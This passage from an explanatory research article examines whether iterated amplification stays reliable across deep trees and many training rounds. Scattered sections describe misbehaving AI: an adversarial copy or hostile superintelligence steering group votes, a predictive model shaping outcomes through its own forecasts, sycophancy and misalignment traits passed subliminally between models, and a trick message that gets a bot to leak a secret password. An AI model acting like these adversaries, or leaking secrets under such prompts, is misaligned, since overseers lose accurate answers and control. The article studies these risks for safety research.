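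This result holds only if the model can represent the expert, the amount at stake does not grow with the length of the task, and the learning problem does not get more complex as the task gets longer. The last condition usually requires one network to handle every step, as language models do. If the expert acts partly at random, as people do, the loss may shrink only with the square root of the number of records, so cutting the loss tenfold can take a hundred times as many records.

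Foster and colleagues found the predicted pattern in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, where longer runs did not make the copy noticeably worse. In a bracket-matching task, the copy did get worse with length, but longer strings of brackets also needed a more complex expert, which made the learning problem larger.

They also proved that DAgger-style questioning can't beat log-loss cloning in general under these conditions, though it can in particular cases. In one such case, which resembles H's work, the expert's first action is very hard to predict but a wrong first action is easy to correct. Cloning uses up its data on the first action, while DAgger can learn the correction from a few runs. H's exact opening subquestion may be similarly hard to predict, but the reaction "that reply doesn't tell me how the city picked the schools" is much easier to learn.

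#### Weak copies and careless experts

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows how these guarantees weaken when their conditions don't hold. Rohatgi and colleagues found that when the models can't represent their expert, log-loss training on sequences of H tokens (their H is a length, not a person) can choose a model whose error, by a standard measure, is about H times that of the best one available. In the worst case, any method that adds up a separate loss for each token has error larger than the best model's by a factor of order H, even if the method queries the expert during training. They also showed, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient algorithm can avoid most of this growth for one simple class of models.

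Another condition fails if the expert makes slips and developers want a copy without them. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model an expert who follows a good policy but, at each step, makes a random move with probability η. For a task of T steps, the number of recorded runs that cloning needs then grows like (1 − η)^−(T+2). At η = 1%, this factor is about 2.8 for a 100-step task and about 24,000 for a 1,000-step task. Few long records are free of slips, so few show good work near the end. If the learner can ask the same expert what to do in situations the learner itself reaches, the requirement grows only polynomially. In tests on modular addition and school mathematics problems, this method did much better than cloning when the expert was very noisy.

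Whether this matters for amplification depends on the target. HCH is built from H, including H's slips, so a faithful copy should reproduce them. But those slips also affect answers higher in the tree, and developers who want to remove them have a harder problem than copying H faithfully.

#### Why robots have it worse

The most pessimistic theorem concerns actions that vary continuously, such as the force in a robot's joint. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert is smooth and predictable and the physical system naturally settles after a disturbance. The proof uses two systems that a learner can't fully distinguish using recordings of the expert. The corrections that steady one system destabilise the other, so any smooth, predictable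 copy risks applying the wrong ones and making each deviation larger than the last. In one simulation, applying no control eventually worked better than every learned policy.

More complex policies or sufficiently varied demonstrations can avoid the result. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies one remedy of each kind: committing to several actions at a time and gathering more varied data.

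The theorem does not apply to text, because a copy can match a discrete token exactly, whereas it will almost always miss a continuous force by a small amount. Simchowitz and colleagues note that with discrete actions, error grows at most polynomially with the number of steps.

### How well the theorems fit a tree of text questions

H′ and M meet the conditions of these theorems to different degrees.

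| Condition | H′, copying single steps | M, copying whole subtrees |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs are discrete | Yes | Yes |
| One network handles every step | Yes | Yes |
| The model can represent its target | Plausible for fifteen minutes of work | No, for deep enough trees |
| The target stays equally complex as the task grows | Yes, if every call has the same time limit | No, each level adds a larger subtree |
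| The expert can answer about the learner's own cases | Yes, at the cost of H's time | Yes, cheaply, once H′ replaces H |
| The learner can recover after a slip | Sometimes, if a later subanswer exposes it | Rarely, since M gives only a final answer |

Foster and colleagues' favourable result therefore fits H′ fairly well. M is closer to their bracket-matching task, or to the models that Rohatgi and colleagues studied.

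Both learners may also violate the condition that the amount at stake is bounded. The condition holds if an answer is simply right or wrong, but not if larger trees handle more consequential questions.

The theorems also describe a single sequence of steps, but a tree branches. Listing its calls in order gives a sequence of N steps, and N grows exponentially with depth, so even error that is quadratic in N does too. If the whole tree were one long transcript of 2,047 calls, N²ε would stay below 1 only if ε were under about 1 in 4 million. But the calls are separate. The top call in the breakfast example involves only four decisions by H′, so the quadratic ceiling within that call is 16ε. Confusion can spread between calls only through the wording of a question passed down or an answer passed up. Short, isolated calls therefore limit distribution shift in a way that one long transcript does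 not.

The closest theoretical match to the tree may be *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), which studies when a model that has learned small skills can carry out tasks built from them. Its guarantee depends on the error on individual skills and on a coverage factor, which reflects how much more often a situation comes up in a full run than in training. Suppose one kind of subquestion makes up 1 in 10,000 training questions but comes up in every run. A model that always gets that kind wrong and everything else right has an average training error of 0.01%, but it makes a mistake in every run. The paper proves that no guarantee can avoid depending on the length of the task, because for any length there is a model that handles every step correctly except the last.

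Developers therefore need to measure ε on the questions that arise in the tree. They could run the tree, draw calls at random, and have H redo them. But a subquestion that appears once in each run of 2,047 calls would turn up only about once in a sample of 2,000 calls.

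## What happens when each model is trained to imitate a system built from the last one?

Errors can also build up from one training round to the next. In round 5, M trains on answers that H or H′ wrote with help from the round-4 model, which trained on answers written with help from the round-3 model, and so on. A mistake that M picks up in one round can therefore enter the training data for the next. The number of rounds is separate from the depth of the tree, so training could continue for a hundred rounds without anyone asking a deeper question, and each round could still introduce new errors.

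A supporter of Christiano's approach wrote *Paul's research agenda FAQ* in 2018, and Christiano endorsed it as a reasonable account. It records the objection that imitation may miss small details and produce a model that is "mostly aligned" but wrong in many subtle ways, which might be tolerable after one round but not after a hundred. The FAQ replies that imitation only gets the new model "off the ground". Most of the guarantee that the model is aligned comes from other training, in which developers reward it for behaviour that H and H's assistants approve of, question it about its reasoning, and search for inputs that make it misbehave.

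In a similar objection, well-meaning assistants each delegate to the next, until the hundredth has a badly distorted idea of what the first person wanted. Christiano hoped to pass on a trait that repairs itself. A "corrigible" model is extremely cautious about whether it is helping, so it asks when it is unsure and tries to become even more cautious. Christiano conceded that this trait might be impossible to teach safely, or less robust than he hoped.

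Neither answer helps much if developers rely on imitation alone. The objection then depends on whether errors from early rounds survive into later ones.

### Why a hundred rounds need not mean a hundred errors

In the breakfast example, H can answer "What was attendance the year before?" from a table. H reads the same table in round 100 as in round 1, so earlier models' mistakes on this question don't affect the new training answer. The answer to Question 1, whether attendance rose, depends on the previous model's answers to smaller questions, so it inherits errors from one round back. The answer to the top question inherits errors from two rounds back.

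Suppose copying makes 1% of answers wrong in each round, and any wrong subanswer makes the answer above it wrong too. The answer to the top question depends on thirteen calls, so M gets it wrong at most 13% of the time in round 3, and the same limit holds in round 100.

Suppose there is no H, and each model trains only on the last one's answers to the same questions. If each round makes 1% of the remaining correct answers wrong and corrects none of the wrong ones, 63% are wrong after 100 rounds.

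The difference comes from H's fresh work at the bottom of the tree. But the calculation rests on three assumptions that can each fail: copying stays equally accurate as the questions get harder, H's subquestions always lead down to something H can answer alone, and errors pass forward only through the content of the answers.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues ran the full loop on five puzzles, with a hand-written program in place of the human H. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that the team put off using a real person because doing so would have introduced complications.

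| Puzzle | Question | How the program split it | Times H′'s training called on the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k rearrangements? | Find its position after half of them, then apply the same number again | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, which is defined from other variables? | Look up the definition, find the values of those variables, combine them | 6,000 |
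| Wildcard search | What do all the entries matching a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*0 add up to? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first stop, ask how far it is from there, add one | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |

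Amplification learned all five tasks with at most a modest slowdown compared with a model trained directly on correct answers. It used about twice as much computation per question, because producing each training answer took between three and ten calls to both M and H′. M was always less accurate than the amplified system it was trained to imitate, but the gap didn't grow uncontrollably.

When the program asked one of the simplest questions, such as whether two points were connected, the correct answer came from the puzzle itself, which gave every round a reliable base. H′ also consulted a running average of M over about 1,000 batches of training instead of the newest version, which made early runs more stable. With the average, a brief lapse in M would have had less effect on the next answers.

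These results show that the loop can be stable when H follows a fixed rule and the simplest answers are always right. The researchers said the experiments give no evidence about whether people can split interesting real problems, or whether a model could learn the messier ways people would split them.

### When the target outgrows the model

M has a fixed size, but Amp(M) improves with each round. The researcher Wei Dai, who discussed the method by email with Christiano, Hubinger and William Saunders, reported that Christiano saw this as a big problem for imitative amplification. Once the amplified system can do things that no model of M's kind can copy, a model that gets "as close as possible" to HCH may not give good answers unless developers have a rather sophisticated notion of closeness.

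The robot that could only stack blocks slowly had this problem from the start, but in amplification the problem can appear after many successful rounds. Suppose Amp(M) can find the attendance of any school in a long report, but M can't do it in one call. Amp(M) always replies with a figure, so M learns to do the same. If M can only narrow the answer down to ten equally likely figures, guessing among them gives a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats per question. Always replying "I can't tell" would be more honest, but its loss would be infinite, because M would give no probability to Amp(M)'s answer. In the next round, H receives M's figure and can't tell whether it is a guess.

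The FAQ describes amplification as two steps forward and distillation as one step back. Limited capacity makes the step back larger. If distillation lost everything amplification gained, M would merely stop improving. Guessing is worse because it puts new errors into the training data.

According to Dai, this problem was one reason Christiano and Ought moved towards approval-based amplification. When H rates answers, H can score "I can't tell" above a wrong figure, even if H would have found the right figure.

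Dai suggested a remedy that keeps imitation, in which the overseer could simplify what it teaches, as a teacher does for a child. It would gradually raise the difficulty, back off if M stopped learning, and try another way to improve M's performance. Dai received no reply. The 2018 experiments had already used part of this idea. Puzzles started at size 8 and grew towards 64, and the size increased only after M could predict at least 85% of the answers in its training data. But the program never simplified its answers to suit M.

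A fuller version might have H′ write "about 90%" where M couldn't learn the exact figure, or "I'd need to look at the table" where M could only guess. Developers would have to find out what M can learn before deciding what to teach it, and M would no longer be copying the best answer H could give. The remedy could make M's answers more honest where it falls short, but M still couldn't do the work of an ever-larger tree in one call.

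### Model collapse and fresh human data

The best-known warning about training models on model output comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They repeatedly trained new models on the output of earlier ones. According to *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), the models first drifted away from the original data and later lost rare events permanently. Scimex's *Using AI to train AI could cause them to collapse* reports that nearly all the language models trained this way tended to repeat phrases.

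Rare events can disappear by chance. Suppose H mentions seasonal illness in one in 100 replies about school attendance. There is a 37% chance that a sample of 100 replies never mentions it. A model trained only on such a sample might never mention illness, and its successors would have no examples to relearn the habit from.

How much error builds up depends on what developers do with the older data. As a simple example, suppose each model learns one number, the average length of H's replies, from a fixed-size sample. The first model learns from H alone. The table shows the typical error in later models' estimates, relative to the first model's error.

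| What each later model learns from | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the last model's replies | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 10% new replies from H, 90% from the last model | 1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| All replies so far, from H and every model | 1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Keeping all the data works well here because each new batch is a smaller share of the total. By round 10, the new batch is a tenth of the data, so its random error moves the estimate only a tenth as far as it would if it were the only data. *Technohybridism* (2026) reports that Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion for generative models, which can avoid collapse if synthetic data accumulate alongside real data instead of replacing them.

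Adding new human data in each round also limits drift. If a share f of the data is new and training adds at most δ of total variation distance per round, the distance from H never exceeds δ/f. With δ = 1% and f = 10%, the limit is 10%. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* cites a proof of a similar limit for KL divergence. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with image-style generators on artificial data, the output stayed stable when 90% of each round's data was new. However, *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that even a small proportion of model output significantly degraded performance in some earlier studies, while others found that mixing in real data reduced or prevented collapse.

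#### How closely does amplification resemble these loops?

The collapse experiments keep human data and model data in separate examples, but in amplification H's work can be part of every example. H chooses the subquestions and writes the final answer, and the previous M supplies only the subanswers, so errors from the last round matter only to the extent that wrong subanswers make H's answer wrong. The product bα, which determines how errors grow in the tree, has the same role here as the share of synthetic data, 1 − f, in a mixture. In both cases, old errors fade if the factor is below 1.

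This makes amplification safer than a loop with no human input, but H's contribution could shrink. H′ replaces H in most of the training, so fresh human work reaches M only through what H′ has learned. Christiano and colleagues also expected that a sophisticated enough M might help choose the subquestions. H would then approve or edit M's plans more often than make new ones, and H's rarer ideas could disappear much as rare phrases do.

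Keeping all the old data is also less attractive in amplification than in the example about reply length, where the correct answer never changes. Amplification's early rounds contain poor answers to hard questions, because M could barely help H then. The 2018 experiments used each question-and-answer pair about ten times and then discarded it. Developers could keep old records of H's simple steps more safely than old answers to large questions.

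Collapse may also be harder to notice in amplification. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. Developers have no natural data for questions that no person can answer alone, so they can't make that comparison.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A model can pass on more than the content of its answers. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, for example by telling it that it was obsessed with cats, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes came to favour cats too, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

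Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start with the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on *any* data can't move the student further from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's own loss. This helps explain the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes a more specific mechanism, in which the student learns a shift in its internal activations that points in nearly the same direction as the teacher's preference.

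Models pass traits to each other much more easily when they are similar, though they don't need to share a starting point. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested small Pythia models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students favoured the target animal more than any comparison student did, and their median increase was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, 19% did, and their median increase was 0.8 points.

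This matters for amplification because developers would probably build M and H′ from the same language model. H′ writes the answers that M copies, so H′ could pass on a quirk that H never had. M could also influence its successor whenever H or H′ reuses the wording of a subanswer. Rewording the subanswer may not prevent this. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model with a strong preference for a particular animal paraphrased unrelated text without changing its meaning. Training on the paraphrases increased the student's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference transferred even when the text expressed dislike of the animal, so checking the content of the paraphrases would not have caught it.

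#### Do the traits grow over many rounds?

In most experiments that repeat the training, traits fade. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, gave a model a preference for owls, then trained ten successive students, each on number sequences from the model before it. The original teacher mentioned owls in every test reply, the first students in 55.6% of theirs, and the tenth in 21.1%. The untreated model never did. When the researchers removed the standard system prompt (the hidden instructions that precede a conversation), the tenth students stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of their internal activity still detected the trait. A check of replies outside the training setting could therefore miss it. The study followed only three chains, and the researchers picked two of the starting teachers because much of their output would pass the filter.

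*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) studied seven traits, including sycophancy and misalignment, in text that openly expressed them. When each new model imitated the last one's output, the traits usually held steady or decayed. In the experiments with free-form documents, the trait clearly increased in only 12 of 270 runs, usually as the models became less coherent. In the chat experiments, most increases disappeared when the researchers reran them with different random seeds.

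Preference training gave a different result. Roe and colleagues repeatedly trained a model to prefer its most recent replies over the original model's, without resetting its weights between rounds. Traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme, while the replies often stayed fairly coherent. Resetting the model to its original weights before each round almost eliminated the growth. Their explanation is that imitation makes a lossy copy of a fixed target, while this preference training pushes the model further in the same direction each round.

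That favours imitative amplification over approval-based amplification on this point, but the imitation runs restarted from the original model each round, whereas the 2018 version of amplification kept training the same M. Also, in approval-based amplification, H decides which reply is better, so a trait would grow only if H tended to reward it, as H might well do with sycophancy.

Researchers also disagree about how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* ties it to LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights, but Tang and colleagues also produced it when training all the weights of a small model. None of these experiments had a person read the teacher's output and write a new answer. A human H who did so would probably block some of the transfer, but an H′ that shares M's origins might not.

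### Answers that confirm themselves

Even with perfect copying, M can settle on a bad answer if the questions are circular. Suppose H receives "Are this agency's figures reliable?" and asks M "Is the agency trustworthy?" When H receives that second question, H asks M whether the agency's figures are reliable. If M answers yes to both, H will too, and another round of training will leave M's answers unchanged. The same is true if M answers no to both, so each pair of answers is a fixed point. Which pair M ends up with may depend on its answers early in training.

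Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, rule this out in theory by requiring every subquestion to be a strict reduction of the question above it, a condition HCH also needs to have a definite answer. H's answers to the questions H answers alone then determine the answers to questions one size larger, and so on, so only one set of answers is possible. The condition also prevents errors from earlier rounds from circulating indefinitely.

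Hubinger and colleagues doubt that people could always meet this requirement, and training covers only a finite depth in any case. Developers could attach a counter to each question, lower it by one with every call, and require H to answer without help when it reaches zero. This guarantees that H eventually answers, but the answer might not be good, since H would end up guessing if the line of questioning were circular.

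Some circular questions are harmless. To find the first stop on a route, the program in the 2018 shortest-path puzzle began by asking M that same question. It compared M's suggestion with a random neighbouring point and kept whichever was closer to the destination. This worked because the program could check the connections itself and each step added one to the distance. That kept wrong distances from supporting each other in a circle, but the agency question has no such check.

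#### A model that anticipates its own training

Hubinger and colleagues are more worried about a capable model that predicts what will happen in the world, including the effects of its own predictions. In their example, a model forecasts a fall in share prices, and if investors trust the forecast and sell, prices fall and the forecast comes true. A model that looks for accurate predictions might favour outcomes that are easy to bring about and predict, whether or not people want them.

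Amplification trains a model M on text that earlier models influenced, which makes M more likely to stop predicting the human H and start predicting itself or other AI systems. Hubinger and colleagues give a reason this might be harmless: if M correctly predicts where amplification will end up, it only gets there sooner, and the result is as safe as amplification would have been.

They give two reasons why that might fail. If several end points are possible, an early prediction could decide which one the process reaches. M might also predict something other than the honest result, such as the output of a hostile AI pretending to take part. Later models predicting the outcome would then have to predict that AI too, so one bad round could corrupt all later rounds.

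The argument depends on how a model generalises. Historical text contains no cases in which the model's own predictions changed what happened, so training on it neither rewards nor penalises accounting for such effects. The 2018 puzzles couldn't test this, since the small networks trained on them learned nothing about the world outside the puzzle.

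## Can unreliable copies be combined into a reliable whole?

Deep trees seemed to require error rates lower than any training method is likely to reach. Engineers have the same problem with hardware, and solve it by running several unreliable parts side by side and comparing their outputs. This could also work for imitated humans if the copies fail on different questions and someone can tell good answers from bad ones.

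### Three copies and a vote

Suppose three copies of H answer the same yes-or-no question, and each is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3ε²(1 − ε), or if all three are, which has probability ε³, for a total of 3ε² − 2ε³. When ε is 1%, the majority of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five is wrong about 0.001% of the time.

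Voting makes a big difference in a tree where every call has to be right. With 2,047 calls and an error rate of ε = 0.1% per call, only 13% of runs avoid all errors. Having three copies handle each call and take a majority vote raises this to 99.4%.

How many calls voting adds depends on how the copies get their subanswers. If three copies agree on the subquestions and share the voted subanswers, the tree needs three times as many calls. If each copy asks its own subquestions, and three copies answer each of those, the number triples again at every level, so at a depth of 10 the bottom level needs about 177,000 times as many calls. With distillation, voting multiplies the calls in each training round by only a fixed factor.

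A program can count "yes" and "no" without mistakes. When the answers are paragraphs, though, someone has to judge which ones agree, and that judge may be another fallible copy. The mathematician John von Neumann analysed faulty vote-counters in lectures that he gave in 1952 and published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics*. He was thinking of electronic parts and nerve cells. Suppose three signals are each wrong with probability e, and the part that takes the majority reverses its output with probability v. The result is then wrong with probability

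v + (1 − 2v)(3e² − 2e³).

Von Neumann analyzed chains of votes, in which the results of one vote feed into the next. If the vote-counters' error rate v is below 1/6, the output's error rate settles a little above v, at 1.03% for v = 1% and 10.7% for v = 8%. If v is 1/6 or more, the output's error rate drifts to 50%, which is no better than a coin toss. So a chain of votes can stay better than chance even when its vote-counters err almost one time in six, but it can't be more reliable than they are.

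The 1/6 limit applies when the three signals are supposed to be the same. A machine also has to combine signals that are supposed to differ, as H does with the answers to three different subquestions, and errors don't cancel in those steps. Von Neumann's full construction alternates the two kinds of step. It works only if each part fails less than 0.73% of the time, and each extra step in the longest chain roughly triples the number of parts. He called it impractical and went on to a design that sends each signal along a large bundle of wires.

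### Copies that argue before they vote

In 2016 Christiano gave the name "reliability amplification" to the problem of building a group that fails significantly less often than its members. He was mainly worried about alignment errors, so he used the mixture described earlier, in which a copy is well-meaning with probability 1 − ε and otherwise an adversary. For a single decision, he proposed this procedure:

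1. Draw three copies at random and let them talk for a while.
2. Ask each copy to propose an action.
3. Ask each copy which of the three proposals it approves of.
4. Pick at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

If ε = 1%, a group contains exactly one adversary 2.9% of the time and two or more only 0.03% of the time, so the result depends mostly on how the group handles a lone adversary. If the adversary's proposal wins one time in three, as it would in a random draw, the group fails about 1% of the time, which is no better than a single copy. If discussion cuts that to one time in ten, the group fails about 0.3% of the time. The well-meaning copies therefore need only be somewhat better than chance at recognising each other or good proposals. Repeating the procedure could reduce failures further.

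Christiano thought that schemes based on imitation needed some way to combine unreliable copies into a more reliable whole. If H combines ten decisions that each have a 1% chance of being bad, and one bad decision spoils the result, the result is bad nearly 10% of the time. M then learns to copy that result, and the next round combines ten decisions from the new M. Errors stay bounded without any voting if bα is below 1, but bα is less likely to be that low when the copies are adversarial than when they make honest mistakes.

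Approval-based training has some built-in protection against occasional errors in H's ratings. If ratings run from 0 to 1 and H's rating is wrong 1% of the time, the average reward for an action changes by at most 0.01. A model that maximises the average should still avoid actions that H strongly dislikes. Christiano added that the protection weakens if training doesn't find the best policy, since the model may then keep some chance of acting badly.

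Richard Möhn, an independent researcher whom Christiano funded, set out to test whether amplification needs this extra step in practice. He planned to take the code from the 2018 puzzle experiments, make the program that played H fail some of the time, and measure how often the trained system failed. He then planned to repeat the test with reinforcement learning instead of imitation. His first report covered a tiny model on easy puzzles, and he said it gave few insights. He left alignment research in 2020 without finishing the comparison.

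### What reliability costs in ability

The copies spend part of their time arguing about proposals, so they have less time to think about the question. Christiano expected each round of voting to make the group slightly less capable, and asked when the gain in reliability is worth that loss. One step of capability amplification, in which H works with M's help, raises ability by Δ′ but multiplies the failure rate by R′. One step of reliability amplification divides the failure rate by R but lowers ability by Δ.

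Cancelling a factor of R′ takes log R′/log R reliability steps, which together cost Δ × log R′/log R in ability. The process makes progress if Δ′ is larger than that cost, or equivalently if

Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

Suppose a capability step gains one unit of ability (Δ′ = 1) and makes failures ten times as common (R′ = 10).

| R | Δ | Reliability steps needed | Ability lost | Net change in ability |
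|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.66 | +0.34 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | +0.6 |

In the middle row, the system can become more capable or stay reliable, but not both. Christiano found it quite plausible that some procedure would meet the condition, but he wasn't sure. This claim is hard to check because he didn't give a scale for measuring Δ and Δ′.

The problem gets much easier if two well-meaning copies can always outvote a lone adversary, because a vote then turns a failure rate of ε into about 3ε². Suppose three capability steps more than make up for the ability lost in one vote. They multiply the failure rate by 1,000, and the vote turns 1,000ε into about 3,000,000ε², which is smaller than ε if ε is below about one in 3 million. But the failure rate can't keep falling, because H isn't perfectly reliable and each distillation adds new errors.

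### When the good answers don't match

A majority vote works only when copies can give the same answer. Christiano imagined a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks among the hundred at random. If the copies with good answers can't recognise that the others are good too, the group can't identify the bad one and fails 1% of the time, however many copies take part. Much of H's work also has many good answers. Two sensible people would rarely ask the same opening subquestion about the breakfast report or write the same verdict.

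Longer work adds a problem, because a first step may make sense only as part of a plan. One copy may want to find out how the city picked the schools, and another to compare the city with its neighbours. If the group adopts the first copy's opening question and the others don't understand the plan behind it, the group depends on a single copy again. Christiano's answer was that the copies would have to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue. In amplification, they could write it in H's notes.

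In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) have one model propose an answer and several checkers vote on whether it is acceptable. If too few approve, the model writes a new one. Because the checkers vote only on the proposed answer, the method doesn't require matching answers and can be used even when a question has thousands of different good ones.

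They tested this on two tasks with six checkers per answer. In one, a user insisted on a wrong solution to a math problem, and GPT-4o-mini gave a wrong answer 62% of the time. With the checkers, 15.6% of the accepted answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost. In the other, a customer-service bot running GPT-3.5 revealed a secret password in 11 of 50 replies to a trick message. With the checkers, 3.2% of the accepted replies were unsafe.

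Watts and Sokol proved that adding checkers can push the failure rate as low as desired, as long as checkers approve some good answer more often than they approve any bad one. Their more cautious estimate is that a one-in-a-trillion failure rate would cost 109 times as much as no checking on the mathematics task, and 160 times as much on the password task. They extrapolated these figures from at most 100 sampled answers per task. A sample that small would almost certainly miss a bad answer that appears once in 10,000 tries and convinces every checker, and adding checkers would make that answer a larger share of the remaining failures. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully verify this approval condition when there are enormously many possible answers.

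Using separate checkers also reduces the loss of thinking time, though it requires more calls. The copy that writes the answer can use all fifteen minutes, and other copies can spend their own fifteen minutes checking it.

Voting doesn't help if the adversary is much more capable than the other copies. Christiano gave the example of two friendly humans deliberating with a malicious superintelligence. The superintelligence would probably steer the outcome even if it lost every vote. It could tip the choice between the humans' two honest proposals towards whichever had a flaw they couldn't see. If the adversary is no smarter than the other copies, they can counter this by favouring the better proposal.

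Imitation is somewhat reassuring here because all the copies come from the same model and should have similar abilities. But a model trained to act like H may be able to do things H can't, so a copy that stopped imitating H could be more capable than the copies still imitating it.

### A million steps without an error

Voting has worked best on tasks where every step has one correct answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

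MAKER used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for each move. Each prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current positions of the disks, and a strategy that determines every move. The model replied with the next move and the new positions. For each move, the system kept sampling replies until one answer had three more votes than any other.

If each reply is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the correct answer wins a race to be k votes ahead with probability

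1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The table assumes that one reply in a thousand is wrong, about the rate the researchers measured for replies of normal length.

| Lead required, k | Chance that one step goes wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically none |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

MAKER solved the puzzle without an error using a lead of three votes. It took a little over three votes per step on average, so somewhat more than 3 million calls in total. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of calls for s steps grows as s ln s.

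Small steps were essential because votes count only if they match exactly, and two replies that each contain many moves rarely agree on all of them. By the researchers' formula, asking for 10,000 moves per call would cost more than 10,000 times as much as asking for one, even if the model's error rate per move were no higher in long replies than in short ones.

The system also discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Long replies often meant the model was confused, and about one in ten of those over 700 tokens was wrong. The filters helped mainly by reducing shared errors. Without them, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than the one or two expected by chance. Even with the filters, one step needed 18 votes, because the model kept misreading which disk was on top of a peg.

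*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) offers a theory of why splitting a task into parts and checking each one can keep errors from accumulating, and treats MAKER as an example of this structure. The theory doesn't cover open-ended debate, because a message in a debate can be persuasive and confidently wrong. For the same reason, it wouldn't cover Christiano's three deliberating copies.

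Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution (carrying out a plan) from insight (finding one). MAKER needed only execution. H's job in amplification includes deciding what to ask, which is closer to insight. In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had models propose ways to split up a multiplication and other models vote on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This setup is more like a tree of imitated calls, but multiplication still has a single right answer that anyone can check.

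### Copies that make the same mistake

Voting can only remove errors that the copies don't share. Suppose every copy fails on the same 0.5% of questions, and each also fails independently on 0.5% of the rest. A single copy then fails about 1% of the time, the same rate as a copy that fails independently on 1% of all questions.

| Copies voting | All errors independent | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
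| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.507% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.5001% |
| Any larger number | approaches 0 | never below 0.5% |

If each call has a 0.5% chance of error, a 2,047-call tree in which every call must be right would succeed only about once in 29,000 runs.

For judgement tasks, the evidence from 2026 is discouraging. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether to accept or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. They model each vote as depending on a hidden score, part of which is common to all the voters, and the correlation ρ is the fraction of the score's variation that comes from the common part. When they sampled the same model several times, the median ρ was 1.00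 and the mean was 0.84, and a majority vote of three samples was hardly better than a single sample.

If ρ stays fixed while the number of voters grows without limit, the majority's error falls only to

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where p is the accuracy of one voter and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For voters that are each right 99% of the time, this gives:

| ρ | Lowest error that a majority can reach |
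|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.001% |
| 0.6 | 0.13% |
| 0.84 | 0.56% |
| 1 | 1% |

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same limit. It also shows that a majority vote is the best way to combine the votes when "yes" and "no" are equally likely and the voters are equally accurate, so no other counting rule would get below the limit in that case.

Developers could try to make the copies differ, for example by giving them different instructions. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that this didn't solve the problem for a system that entered a mathematics competition. The paper measures the loss by counting N attempts with an average error correlation of r as N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent votes. (This r is the correlation between the errors themselves, not the hidden ρ above.) At r = 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth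 only 3.3.

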